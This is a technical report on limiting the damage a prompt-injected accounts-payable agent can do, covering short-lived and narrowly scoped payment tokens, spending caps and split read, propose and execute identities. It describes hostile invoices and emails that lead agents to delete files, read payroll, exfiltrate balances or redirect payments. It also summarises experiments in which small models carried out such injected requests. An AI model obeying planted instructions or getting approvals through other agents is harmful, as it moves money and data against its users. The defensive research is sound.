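Published lifetimes vary widely. Microsoft's ordinary access tokens last about an hour. An early *Transaction Tokens draft* suggests lifetimes of minutes, such as five, for tokens that services pass along a chain of calls. Santos-Grueiro tested reservations lasting from 10 milliseconds to 10 seconds. None of these sources sets a lifetime for an accounts-payable agent, but they support reasonable starting points for its three kinds of work.

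| Work | Starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 minutes to an hour, with a limit on records | A read token can't move money, but a thief can copy confidential data quickly |
| Proposing a payment | 5 to 10 minutes, for one invoice | A proposal has no effect until someone approves it, so the main risk is a flood of false ones |
| Executing an approved payment | 10 to 60 seconds, single-use, issued after approval | The payment may be irreversible, and the agent has nothing left to read or decide |

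The approval's lifetime is separate from the credential's. A treasurer can approve a payment on Friday for the following Monday. The software should request the execution token on Monday, just before it pays, and check then that her approval still stands.

The company can refine these figures by timing each step on a busy day, since timings from a quiet system can be misleading. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, when one program handled sixteen requests at once, the typical delay grew to 342 milliseconds and almost no requests finished within 100 milliseconds. With a separate program for each request, over 95% finished within that limit, and a lifetime of 300 milliseconds was enough for nearly all of them. If a lifetime that suits the work still allows too large a loss, the company should lower the spending cap before shortening the lifetime further.

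The choice of lifetime matters most when revocation is slow. IDPro, an association of identity specialists, recommends revoking tokens in real time and places particular emphasis on token lifetimes where an organization can't. A bank that checks tokens offline can't revoke them in real time.

If Bank A offers only one-hour tokens, the company can keep the token in its credential broker and have the broker make the payment. The agent gets permission to use the broker for 30 seconds. After that, the broker rejects the agent's requests, even though the bank's token is still valid.

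## How narrowly can a credential describe a payment?

A token that expires in ten seconds limits when a thief or a deceived agent can act, but if it permits any payment, they can still send a company's whole balance to a stranger. Narrowing the token's scope limits where they can send the money.

### Four scopes for one invoice

Suppose the paying account at Bank A holds $2 million, and hostile text in an invoice now controls the agent's choices. The agent could pay Norwood the $18,400 with any of the four tokens below, but they differ in what else they allow.

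| Scope | What the deceived agent could do | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Any action at Bank A | Pay anyone, read the payroll, change account settings | $2 million and confidential data |
| Transfers only | Pay anyone any amount | $2 million |
| Transfers of up to $20,000 each | Pay anyone, as often as the bank allows | $2 million, in 100 payments |
| One transfer of $18,400 to Norwood's account for this invoice | Pay Norwood too early, or for boxes that never arrived | $18,400, to a known supplier |

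The first three scopes allow the same financial loss. A limit on each payment only forces the attacker to make a hundred payments, which software can do within minutes. Naming the payee provides most of the protection, because an attacker gains nothing from a payment to Norwood unless the attacker is Norwood or controls its account.

Some useful scopes fall between the last two. For example, the company could allow payments of up to $20,000 to any supplier in its master file. An attacker would first need to get an account number into that file, as in the forged email about Norwood's new bank account. This scope is easier to manage than a new one for every invoice, but a dishonest supplier could exploit it repeatedly.

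### Putting the invoice in the token

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as `payments.create`, with no place for a payee or an amount. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), define a field that can hold such details. Their main example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A". Adapted to Norwood's invoice, the request might look like this:

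```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "payment_initiation",
      "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
      "locations": ["bank-a-payment-service"],
      "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "18400.00" },
      "creditorName": "Norwood Packaging",
      "creditorAccount": { "account": "norwood-account-on-file" },
      "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice NP-1047"
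    }
  ]
}
```

The company's broker sends this request to Bank A's token server, which asks the treasurer to approve the payee and the amount. If she does, the server issues a token containing these details. The payment service then checks the agent's payment against the token and refuses a request for $18,401 or for a different account. The two actions cover steps 6 and 7 of the invoice job, paying and confirming. The standard's example also permits cancelling the payment, which this agent doesn't need.

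These details also close the gap in DPoP, whose proof does not cover the body of a request. If an attacker at an intermediate server changed the payee, the request would no longer match the token, which Bank A's server signed.

Nothing in the example limits the agent to one payment. The standard's common fields describe places, actions, kinds of data, specific resources and levels of privilege, but not the number of uses. Bank A has to add that limit itself, for instance by accepting each token's identifier only once.

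As in token exchange, a single object covers every combination of the values it lists, so a company that wants only some of those combinations has to write separate objects.

A larger difficulty is that each bank defines its own request types. Bank A's server must reject any field it doesn't recognize, and Bank B may use different names for the same fields. Zehavi (2026), of Raiffeisen Bank International, notes in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that the standard gives software no way to look up what a bank expects, so the two sides have to agree on it separately. Zehavi's proposal, still a draft, would let software discover the format automatically and learn which details are missing from a rejected request.

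There is also no standard way to determine whether one request permits less than another. Permission to write includes permission to read in some systems but not in others, so a broker meant to issue only narrower tokens needs comparison rules for each type of request. The standard compares text exactly, which makes "Norwood Packaging" and "Norwood Packaging Inc." different payees. An account number is therefore a safer basis for the check than a name.

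### Dynamic linking in Europe

European payment law already requires something similar when people approve payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers cases in which a bank must check a customer's identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. The check produces an authentication code that the bank may accept only once.

For online payments, the bank must also show the payer the amount and the payee, and tie the code to both, so that changing either one invalidates the code. The regulation calls this dynamic linking. If malicious software substitutes another account after the treasurer confirms Norwood's payment, her code no longer works. Dynamic linking doesn't protect her if the screen already showed the wrong account when she confirmed.

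Large batches are harder to describe precisely. The code for a batch has to be specific to its total amount and its payees. On that wording alone, someone could swap the amounts of two payments without changing anything the code covers. A batch file may also contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question published by the European Banking Authority (EBA). Another EBA question, *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, asks whether the code could cover only a meaningful part of the payee's identifier. A shorter identifier would be easier to process, but it might let through a payment to an account with a similar identifier.

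The regulation is a precedent for narrow payment credentials, but it does not require them for every company's agent. It applies to payment providers in the European Union, which may skip the two-part check for dedicated corporate payment systems if regulators are satisfied that those systems are equally secure. Providers may also skip it for payees on a list the customer created earlier, although changing the list requires the check. The company could treat its supplier master file the same way, with strict control over changes and a lighter check on each payment.

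The European Union is replacing these payment rules. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), Parliament has provisionally scheduled its final vote for December 14, 2026, and most of the new provisions will not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### The same request with four credentials

Credentials are hard to compare because a language model may behave differently each time. If an agent deletes a file while using one token but behaves well while using another, the second token may have prevented nothing. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) avoided this problem with paired replay. He recorded the next request a model made after reading hostile text, then reset the test system and submitted the same request under each of four credential policies.

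One of the four policies used a broad bearer token that permitted any action on any resource. This token was still signed, had an expiry time, and had a specific audience and task. A second policy used a token limited to the actions and resources the task required. The remaining two used the same limits, but one also checked the sender's key (DPoP) and the other passed the decision to a separate program, Open Policy Agent.

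Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, and ran each one ten times on five small models that can run on a local computer. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a report, and the retrieved text contained an instruction to delete the report. One of the models, Gemma, requested the deletion. The service deleted the report when the request used the broad token and refused when it used any of the other three.

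| Model | Requests outside the task | Harmful requests carried out with the broad token | With any of the scoped policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 of 1,280 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 of 1,267 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 of 1,280 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 of 1,277 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 of 1,270 (8.9%) | 0 |

The models made a total of 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and the service carried out 1,649 of them with the broad token. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, such as naming a calendar that didn't exist, so they can't be counted as requests that the narrow scopes stopped. The scopes also did not make the models more trustworthy, since every policy received the same bad requests.

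Another scenario shows why a scope has to name the resource as well as the action. The user asked about an inventory file, but hostile text contained an instruction to read the payroll file instead. A token for reading any file would have allowed both requests. The scoped token allowed access only to the inventory file, so the service refused the request for the payroll file.

Hagverdiyev points out that correct software should produce this result of zero. The experiment is more useful for measuring how often small models would otherwise have caused harm and how they respond to a refusal. After a refusal, Qwen3 always either made a permitted request or stopped using tools. Mistral did so in about 54% of cases, though none of the models' further requests caused harm.

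The narrow scopes blocked none of the 2,463 permitted requests that the models made after reading hostile text. This result is less reassuring because Hagverdiyev wrote both the scopes and the tasks, and so knew what each task needed. A company writing scopes for next month's invoices would not have that knowledge.

The key check and Open Policy Agent provided no additional benefit on this measure because scope alone had already stopped every harmful request. They could still be worth having. The main experiment included no stolen tokens, so it did not test the key check's protection against them.

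The hostile instructions were also simple. Hagverdiyev tried the scenarios on two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and collected 253 and 234 valid responses after attacks. Neither model made a request outside its task in those responses, so the narrow scopes had nothing to block. A more skillful attack might produce such requests.

A smaller test used six tasks from AgentDojo, including paying a bill, changing a rent payment and making a refund. One of the small models, Llama 3.2, attempted them with and without hostile text.

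| Condition | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, broad access | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| No attack, scoped access | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Attack, broad access | 5 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Attack, scoped access | 6 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Narrow scopes again stopped the attacks, but the model performed so poorly that the test provides little evidence of how much they hinder legitimate work. A capable agent might need permissions that this one never tried to use. The model failed most tasks even without an attack, often because it produced requests the software could not read. In the refund task, it never reached the hostile text.

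### When the amount depends on the task

A token can specify an exact amount, such as $18,400, only if someone knows the amount before the token is issued. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requirement rules out many tasks people would give an agent. For example, a person might ask an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, and nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance.

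A general permission to make transfers allows any amount. A limit of $500 would let a deceived agent pay $499 when the user wanted to pay $100. Rich Authorization Requests can specify an exact amount, but for a task with several steps, the user may have to approve each step as its values become known. Sharma and colleagues expect people who face many approval requests to turn on automatic approval.

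The PAuth system has the user approve the task. In the paper's example, a user with a Citi credit card and a Chase bank account instructs an agent to pay a quarter of the card balance from Chase if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the instruction so that the agent can't change it, and both banks receive a copy.

Each bank's own language model translates the instruction into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the part that concerns that bank, which the paper calls a slice. Chase's slice permits one kind of transfer:

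payee = the user's Citi card

amount = Citi balance ÷ 4

condition: Citi balance > $1,000

The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the balance and the request that produced it. When the agent asks Chase to transfer $300, it attaches this envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300. The amount and the payee match, so Chase makes the payment.

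If hostile text leads the agent to request $301 or name another payee, the request no longer matches, and Chase asks the user about that specific transfer. The agent can't claim that the balance was higher, because it can't forge Citi's signature.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 16 of them in banking, and on 634 adversarial requests that changed an amount or a payee, used a tool the task didn't call for, or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all the tasks and blocked all the adversarial requests. "Blocked" means the system would prompt the user for permission, so a user who approves without reading could still let an attack through.

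The perfect score for legitimate tasks also depended on rewriting some of them. In their original wording, only 71 of the 100 went through without a question to the user. The others left out details or referred to a file that the agent had to read. For example, the request to "update my rent payment" needed an added sentence stating the new amount, $1,200.

### What PAuth takes for granted

PAuth depends on each bank's model translating the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for all the tasks and three other models for some, and found no errors. Two members of the team also inspected every slice. However, a model that mistranslated 3% of tasks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 100 in a row right, and the test tasks were clearer than many real instructions.

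They argue that a mistranslation would usually block a legitimate payment, because the bank refuses anything the slice does not permit. A faulty slice would allow an attack only if it happened to match the attacker's payee and amount. This argument is good for theft but weaker for conditions the user puts on a payment. Suppose the user allows a $200 payment only if the balance is over $1,000. If Chase's model leaves out that condition, Chase would accept the payment with a balance of $800. The agent might misread the instruction in the same way, particularly if it runs a similar model, and its mistake would then pass the check.

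The bank's model doesn't read invoices or web pages, which protects it from most hostile text. But it receives tool descriptions from every connected service, and a malicious service could try to put instructions for the model in them.

In the researchers' software, an untrusted intermediary passes each service's public key to the others. Unless the banks confirm those keys in some other way, a compromised intermediary could replace Citi's key with its own and sign a false balance as Citi.

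Sharma and colleagues leave some problems to the banks. The balance may change after Citi reports it, and an agent might repeat an approved request in another session. They also assume that users review each task carefully before signing it, and that a bank tells the truth about its own accounts. The banks see the full text of each task, so one bank could learn what the company is doing at another.

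The main difficulty for the accounts-payable agent is that the amount may be given only in the invoice. If the treasurer writes "pay Norwood's October invoice", the amount is in a document that only a language model can interpret. PAuth treats such a value as unpredictable and requires her to approve it. If she writes "pay Norwood $18,400", the bank can check the payment against her instruction, but a Rich Authorization Request could also make that check possible.

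The company might instead have its ledger supply the amount in a signed envelope. But in step 3 of the invoice job, the agent enters the amount owed into the ledger from the invoice, so the ledger could return a false amount with a valid signature. The purchase order is a better source because the company's staff wrote it before the invoice arrived.

A company can use PAuth without every bank changing its systems by running the checks in its own trusted intermediary, which keeps the bank's ordinary OAuth token and uses it only for payments that match. The credential broker could do this job, but the protection would then depend on the broker rather than the bank. Each translation costs between $0.002 and $0.038 in model fees.

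### Who writes the scope

A narrow scope is only as reliable as the information used to write it. If the accounts-payable agent writes the scope itself, an attacker can use text in an invoice to get their chosen payee into it, and the bank will then enforce that scope. A person can write the scope instead, but copying out the details of every invoice takes about as much work as making the payments.

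Fixed code can supply most of the payment details. The company's policy service can take the amount from the purchase order, the account number from the supplier master file and the currency from the supplier's contract. The agent supplies only the invoice number. If the three records agree, the policy service requests a token with those details from Bank A. A manipulated agent could still supply the wrong invoice number, but it could not invent a payee.

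This approach fails when the records disagree for innocent reasons. Norwood may deliver only part of an order or add a freight charge. It may also offer 2% off for early payment, which makes the correct amount $18,032, and a token for exactly $18,400 would block that payment. Each refusal takes someone's time, and a company that gets too many will be tempted to give the agent a broader token.

The company can reduce these refusals by loosening the less dangerous limits first. A token for "up to $18,400" to Norwood covers both the discount and a partial delivery, and still can't be used to pay an attacker elsewhere. Allowing 3% above the purchase order would cover some freight charges, but could cost the company up to $552 per invoice if Norwood is dishonest. Loosening the payee limit would be much more dangerous and is seldom justified. If the invoice gives a new account number, someone should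 call Norwood on a phone number the company already has.

### Many small payments

Each payment can be within a credential's scope even when the total is far too large. During development, Hagverdiyev saw an agent make a legitimate payment twice, and the scope allowed both because it did not account for earlier payments. He later built a rule that counted payments, but the agent never reached the limit in the test, so the result was inconclusive.

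European rules combine a limit on each payment with a limit on the running total. Under the European Commission's regulation, a bank may skip the two-part identity check for an online payment of up to €30, but only if the customer's earlier payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Because the rule counts only earlier payments, a customer who has spent €100 can spend another €30, for a total of €130. A company that wants a strict limit would need to count the new payment too.

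Let *S* be the total of recent payments, including those still in progress, and let *C* be the limit. The policy service should approve a new payment of amount *a* only if

*S* + *a* ≤ *C*

"Recent" could mean the last 24 hours, which avoids the problem of a cap that resets at midnight.

The company can apply the same rule to a single invoice. If Norwood delivers in three parts, the agent can make three payments, as long as they total no more than $18,400.

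### One limit for two banks

Suppose the company later lets the agent pay some suppliers from Bank B and wants it to spend no more than $25,000 across both banks in any 24 hours. Neither bank sees the other's payments, so a $25,000 limit at each bank would allow up to $50,000. The table compares separate limits with one shared limit for four requests made within an hour.

| Request | Separate limits | Shared limit |
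|---|---|---|
| $18,400 from Bank A | Approve, Bank A total $18,400 | Approve, total $18,400 |
| $6,000 from Bank B | Approve, Bank B total $6,000 | Approve, total $24,400 |
| $6,000 from Bank A | Approve, Bank A total $24,400 | Refuse, total would be $30,400 |
| $18,000 from Bank B | Approve, Bank B total $24,000 | Refuse, total would be $42,400 |

With separate limits, the agent spends $48,400. The company could divide its $25,000 between the banks, but if each had a limit of $12,500, neither could pay Norwood's invoice.

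A shared limit requires one running total outside both banks. The company's credential broker can keep this total because the agent must get every payment credential from it. Before issuing a credential, the broker converts the payment to a common currency, checks that it fits within the limit, and adds it to the total.

The broker has to check the total and add to it in one operation. Otherwise, if two agents each request $18,400 at the same moment, it might check both requests against a total of zero and approve $36,800. If a bank doesn't confirm whether a payment went through, the broker should keep counting it until the bank reports that it failed. Subtracting it too early would let the agent spend that amount again.

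A shared limit can also block legitimate work. An attacker might use false invoices to use up the day's $25,000 and leave genuine suppliers unpaid. Smaller limits for each supplier make this harder, because one supplier's invoices can use only part of the total. The company also needs a way for a person to approve more spending on an unusually busy day.

The broker's total does not include payments made with credentials it didn't issue, and an attacker who takes over the broker can ignore its limit, so the company still needs a cap at each bank. If both banks cap payments at $25,000 a day, the attacker could take at most $50,000 a day.

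## How do separate read, propose and execute identities divide the work?

A spending limit caps how much an agent can pay, but the same agent may still read the invoice, decide to pay it and send the payment. Deceptive text that the agent reads can then affect both the decision and the payment. Companies guard against dishonest or careless staff through separation of duties, the rule that no single party can both prepare and complete a sensitive transaction. They can apply the same rule to agents by assigning reading, proposing and executing to three identities with separate credentials.

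### From paper vouchers to computers

In a traditional accounts office, one person prepares a payment and another releases it. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) describes a version with three steps. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the check, so all three would have to collude to steal money this way.

Banks separate these duties among their own staff. The FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a guide for examiners from the US agency that insures bank deposits, asks whether different people set access rights, originate payment orders and approve them. Transfers over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, are immediate and irrevocable, so a review after the transfer is too late to stop it.

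David Clark and David Wilson stated the rule formally for computer systems in 1987. In their model, users may change accounts only through certified programs. The system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which data. For example, an entry might let Tom run "prepare voucher" on the voucher file. A security officer certifies that the list keeps conflicting duties apart. Their paper prompted a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

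Clark and Wilson's list fixes each person's duties in advance. Sandhu argues that offices need more flexibility, so that Tom can prepare one voucher and issue the check for another, but never do both for the same voucher. His system records on each voucher who performed each step, and blocks Tom from issuing a check for a voucher he prepared. Nash and Poland also found Clark and Wilson's rules too narrow. They describe a widely used commercial product that enforced a sensible separation of duties in financial transactions without meeting those rules.

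Sandhu also distinguishes a voucher, which exists for one payment, from an account, which lasts for years. In his design, an account can change only through a step on a voucher. The accounts-payable agent's proposals can work like these vouchers, so that the ledger and the balance at Bank A change only when the company carries out an approved proposal.

Dividing work among three clerks protects an office because three people seldom agree to steal, but one hostile invoice could deceive three agents that run the same model. Separate credentials would achieve little if all three agents read that invoice, so the company has to limit what each identity reads as well as what it may do.

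### The rights of each identity

The table applies the division to the five systems in the invoice job, plus the queue that holds proposals.

| System | Reader | Proposer | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | May open invoices, but not send, forward or delete mail | No access | No access |
| Ledger | May read orders, deliveries and invoices, but not change them | No access | May make the exact entry in an approved proposal |
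| Supplier master file | May look up a supplier, but not edit its record | No access | May fetch the account number for one supplier reference, but not edit it |
| Bank A | May see balances and payment status, but not pay | No access | May make an approved payment and check its status, but not change limits |
| Bank B | May see balances, but not pay | No access | No access |
| Proposal queue | No access | May add a proposal, but not edit or approve one | May fetch approved proposals and mark them as done |

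The proposer needs no access to the mailbox or the banks because the reader passes it the few facts it needs, such as the invoice number and amount. It can use a language model to decide what to propose. The executor should preferably be fixed code without a language model. It reads only fields with a set format and never receives the invoice, an email or the proposer's reasons, so no instruction in those texts can influence it.

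The two ledger changes in the invoice job, recording the debt and closing the invoice, also go through the queue. A fixed rule could approve a ledger entry that matches the purchase order, while the treasurer approves the payment. Otherwise she would approve three proposals for every invoice and might stop reading them.

Neither the proposer nor the executor may edit the supplier master file or the approval rules. An identity that could change Norwood's account number could redirect a payment the treasurer had approved. One that could raise the limit for automatic approval could get larger payments through without her approval.

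Some banking products already offer part of this division. *Meow's AI Agent Banking Security Architecture* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes three levels of access to accounts at Meow, a financial services company. A read-only agent sees balances and statements. An agent with "request-to-spend" access can also create a transfer. If the approval policy is on, the transfer stays pending until a person approves it. A fully autonomous agent pays without approval. Each level includes the ones below it, so an agent that requests payments can also read the account. A company could still give a read-only credential to one agent and a request-to-spend credential to another, and leave execution to Meow.

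### One proposal, field by field

The proposal to pay Norwood might look like this:

```json
{
  "payee": "supplier-0412",
  "amount": "18400.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "invoice": "NP-1047",
  "pay_from": "bank-a-main",
  "expires": "2026-10-09T17:00:00Z",
  "payee_version": 7,
  "digest": "4be19c..."
}
```

The proposer supplies the first six fields, and the queue's own software adds the last two.

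| Field | What it contains | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| `payee` | A reference to Norwood's record, not an account number | A new account number copied from an invoice |
| `amount` | A decimal number within the company's limits | Words, formulas or ranges that programs might interpret differently |
| `currency` | One code from a fixed list | Paying 18,400 in a more valuable currency |
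| `invoice` | The number of an unpaid invoice in the ledger | Paying twice, or paying for nothing |
| `pay_from` | One account that the agent may use | A payment from payroll or Bank B |
| `expires` | The last moment at which the payment may start | Someone using a forgotten approval weeks later |
| `payee_version` | The version of Norwood's record when the proposal arrived | A change to the account number after approval |
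| `digest` | A short string calculated from all the other fields | Any change to the proposal after approval |

There is no field for comments or reasons. The proposal has to last long enough for the treasurer to review it, so it usually expires after the proposer's credential does.

A digest works like a fingerprint of a text. If anyone changes a character, the software calculates a different digest, and nobody can practically find a second text with the same one. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, use this method to tie an approval to one exact request. For a proposal *p*, their formula is

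*h* = HMAC-SHA256(*k*, Canon(*p*))

Canon(*p*) writes the fields in a fixed order and format, so the same proposal always produces the same text. Only the trusted software that creates and checks digests has the secret key *k*. The queue calculates *h* and shows the treasurer the fields it used. If she approves, the approval service signs a record that contains *h*.

The executor later fetches the proposal and recalculates its digest. It pays only if the result matches the digest in the signed approval, the proposal has not expired, and nobody has already used the approval. If an attacker has changed $18,400 to $184,000 in the queue, the two digests differ and the executor refuses to pay. Replacing the digest in the proposal would not help the attacker, because the executor checks against the digest in the approval, and the attacker can't sign a new approval.

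Ma and Schmid tried four attacks on an approved payment. They raised the amount from $100 to $10,000, redirected the money, forged an approval and reused an old one. The executor refused all four and made the legitimate payment. When they turned off this protection, all four attacks succeeded. Five requests are too few to measure how well the protection works, but a larger set of tests gave the same result, with the executor refusing 25 attacks and accepting four legitimate requests.

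Checking a digest before an approved action runs can detect changes only to the data that the digest covers. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that approves an agent's actions on a Windows computer. Its first version checked a digest of the action's description but not of the file that the action would run, so an attacker could get approval for a harmless file and then replace it. In two of seven tests of such changes, the system deleted a decoy file. After Jing made the system check the file's digest too, none of the replacement files ran in the seven tests.

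The supplier reference creates the same weakness in the payment example. If someone changes Norwood's account number after the treasurer approves the payment, "supplier-0412" stays the same, so a digest that covers only the reference doesn't change either. Including the record's version in the digest solves this, provided the executor checks the version before it pays. Ma and Schmid similarly include the versions of any records that can change.

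The digest proves that the treasurer approved this proposal, but not that the proposal was correct.

### Why one reader should not see everything

An agent with a read-only identity can still leak what it reads. Suppose it can open the mailbox, both bank accounts and any web page. An attacker sends an email instructing it to open a web address that ends with the company's balance. The agent's software treats this as reading a page, but the request sends the balance to the website's owner. The read-only identity should therefore have no unrestricted web access and no way to send mail.

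The company should also split reading by system. A mailbox reader handles the most dangerous text, so it should have no access to balances or suppliers' bank details. A separate bank reader can access balances but not email. Fixed code can do most of the bank reading and leave out the payment references that strangers write. Each reader returns only a few fields in a set format.

Proposals can also leak data. If a proposal had a free-text message for the payee, a deceived agent could put the company's balance in the message, and the supplier would receive it with the payment. To prevent this, the executor can build the payment reference from the invoice number.

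Ma and Schmid tested whether controlling agents' actions is enough to prevent leaks. Their system can replace confidential data with reference numbers, which only trusted software can look up, and give the agent a short summary. They ran 24 attack scenarios and counted leaks in messages between agents. Five scenarios leaked when the system controlled actions without using reference numbers, and none leaked when it used reference numbers without controlling actions. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because blocking a payment cannot take back a secret that an agent has already passed on.

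Other designs split reading and acting between two language models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a "quarantined" model that reads untrusted text without access to tools, and a "privileged" model that has tools but never sees the text. In *Twin Agent* (2026), an "Explore Agent" reads everything and sends compact hints to a "Safe Agent". Hints allow more varied work than a fixed set of fields, but a hint written in words might carry part of a hostile instruction. The company has little reason to accept that risk, because an invoice number and an amount are enough for most of what the accounts-payable agent does.

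### Thin evidence for the division itself

Jing's experiment tests separation of duties more directly. One part of the system plans actions, another applies fixed rules, a third carries out what the rules allow, and a fourth reviews the records. The benchmark includes 117 working attacks that disguise a dangerous command, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual way.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks allowed | Legitimate tasks refused |
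|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0 of 54 |
| Fixed rules check the command's text | 43.6% | 0 of 54 |
| All four parts | 30.8% | 0 of 54 |
| All four parts, inside a sandbox | 7.7% | 6 of 54 |

A sandbox is a restriction the operating system places on what a program can reach. It accounts for the fall from 30.8% to 7.7%, although Jing got the 7.7% by simulating the sandbox's effect. With the real sandbox, 7.6% of attacks took effect, but they were not the attacks the simulation had predicted. Turning the real sandbox off let through 45 of 88 attacks it had stopped.

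These figures also leave out the main benefit of a second person. When the rules required a person's approval, Jing, an independent researcher, counted the action as if the agent had approved it itself. This is a sensible worst case, but the experiment therefore measured the rules and the sandbox rather than an independent approver. Jing tested only one computer and no payments.

Ma and Schmid's tests come closer to ordinary office work. They ran AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Attacks succeeded 31.48% of the time without protection and 0.64% with SecureClaw. When there were no attacks, SecureClaw reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.10% to 60.82%. The policy permitted all four attacks that succeeded against SecureClaw. In three of them, the kind of action was permitted but the attacker chose whom it affected, which is why a proposal has to specify the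 payee.

Both experiments support tying approvals to exact actions and enforcing limits outside the model. Neither involved a real bank or compared three identities with a single one, so the benefit of separate identities is mostly inferred from these results and from long practice in accounting.

A company can come closest to Jing's sandbox by restricting access both at Bank A and in the company's own network. The bank should refuse payment requests from every identity except the executor, and the network should block the reader and the proposer from reaching the bank's payment service. These restrictions still apply if the reader or the proposer is deceived and the company's own rules have a gap.

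### How the division fails in practice

A company can design separate read, propose and execute identities but still run one program that holds all three credentials. It may be tempted to do this because one program is easier to install. Malicious code in that program can then use any of the credentials, as can a model that can search the program's files. FDIC examiners check for a similar problem at banks, where no employee authorized to send wires should have more than one set of credentials.

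The proposer may also be able to approve its own work, sometimes because a developer has given it both permissions. Kovrr, a company quoted by Jing, warns of a less obvious case, in which agents get around separation of duties by sending approvals through each other. If the proposer can message an "approval agent" that runs the same model, a persuasive message may be enough to get approval. Fixed rules or a person should decide whether to approve a proposal.

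A "draft" may have effects before anyone approves it. One bank might hold a draft payment forever, while another might send it on its due date unless someone cancels it. A draft may also reserve funds or trigger an email to the supplier. Meow handles card spending differently from transfers, using spending limits and restrictions on types of merchant instead of approval for each payment.

Finally, one administrator account may be able to take every role. The FDIC's guide says administrators who create and delete users should not be able to make transactions. That restriction is weak if an administrator can create a new user and log in as that user. Programmers can have the same power over automated systems. Sandhu recommends using separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a payment, even when software makes the decisions, and making sure that no programmer can modify all three.

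Each failure has a simple test, which the company should run on a test system with accounts it owns.

| Failure | Test | The division has failed if |
|---|---|---|
| One process holds every credential | Run commands as the reader's program, search its files and memory, and ask the broker for a payment token | The tester finds or receives a credential that can propose or pay |
| The proposer can approve | Submit a proposal that needs a person's approval, then try to approve it with the proposer's credential, through other agents and by editing the rules | The proposal becomes approved without that person |
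| A draft has effects | Create a $1 payment, leave it unapproved until after its due date, and check the bank, ledger and supplier's mailbox | Money moves, the available balance falls or the supplier gets a message |
| One administrator can take every role | Ask one administrator to propose, approve and execute a $1 payment, with role changes and password resets allowed | The payment goes through without a second person |

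The company should run these tests even if it has already reviewed the design. Jing found four faults in the system by running it and none by reviewing the design. One fault made two kinds of request fail every time, which looked like strictness in the overall results. The company should therefore include a legitimate payment in its tests and confirm that it goes through.

### One identity whose rights change with the task

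The alternative is to keep one agent identity and change what it may do at each step. The agent gets a token to read the mailbox, then one to read the ledger, and finally one to pay. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) describes such a design for a customer service agent that issues refunds. Auth0 sells identity software, so the article shows what its product offers but doesn't show how well the design works.

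In Auth0's example, the agent has no standing permission to issue refunds. As with a credential broker, software outside the model checks each request. For a small refund, it obtains a short-lived token for that refund to a specific customer. For a $2,000 refund, the user gets a phone notification showing the amount and customer, and the server issues a token for that refund only if the user approves.

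This design still separates duties, since a person approves what the agent prepares. It is also simpler, because the three identities in the earlier table need ten grants of access across the five systems and the queue, and someone has to set up and review each one. A single agent also retains what it has read. If Bank A rejects Norwood's payment, the agent can immediately compare the error with the invoice, whereas a separate executor can report only an error code.

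A single identity can be nearly as safe as separate ones if its payment token permits exactly one approved payment. A deceived agent that holds a token for $18,400 to Norwood's account can do little more than an executor could. The designs differ more when something else goes wrong, such as a faulty update that makes the policy service approve every request. An agent with one identity, deceived by an email, could then get a token to pay the attacker. With separate identities, the attacker would still have to defeat another control, because Bank A would refuse payment requests from the reader and the proposer, and the executor would require an approval signed by another service.

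That advantage disappears if one server issues the approvals, the identities and the tokens, because a single fault there could affect them all. A company should therefore focus on separating the program that reads invoices from the one that pays them. If Bank A can issue tokens for exact payments after the treasurer's approval, one agent identity may be enough for small amounts. If the bank issues only tokens with a general permission to pay, the company should keep them in a separate executor. A credential broker that makes the bank's calls itself can be that executor if it checks the signed approval before it pays.

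## Can a hostile document still cause a payment when every credential is valid?

Yes, because a credential limits what a program may do but can't show whether the information behind a request is true. Suppose a criminal learns about the company's order with Norwood Packaging and sends an invoice in Norwood's name. The invoice lists the real purchase order and the correct amount, $18,400, but gives the criminal's account number. Suppose also that the model accepts the new number, either because of hidden instructions in the invoice or because a change of bank seems plausible.

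### One invoice and five designs

If the agent holds a permanent key that permits every action at Bank A, nothing stops it from sending $18,400 to the criminal. The key will still work next week, when the agent may receive another false invoice for more money.

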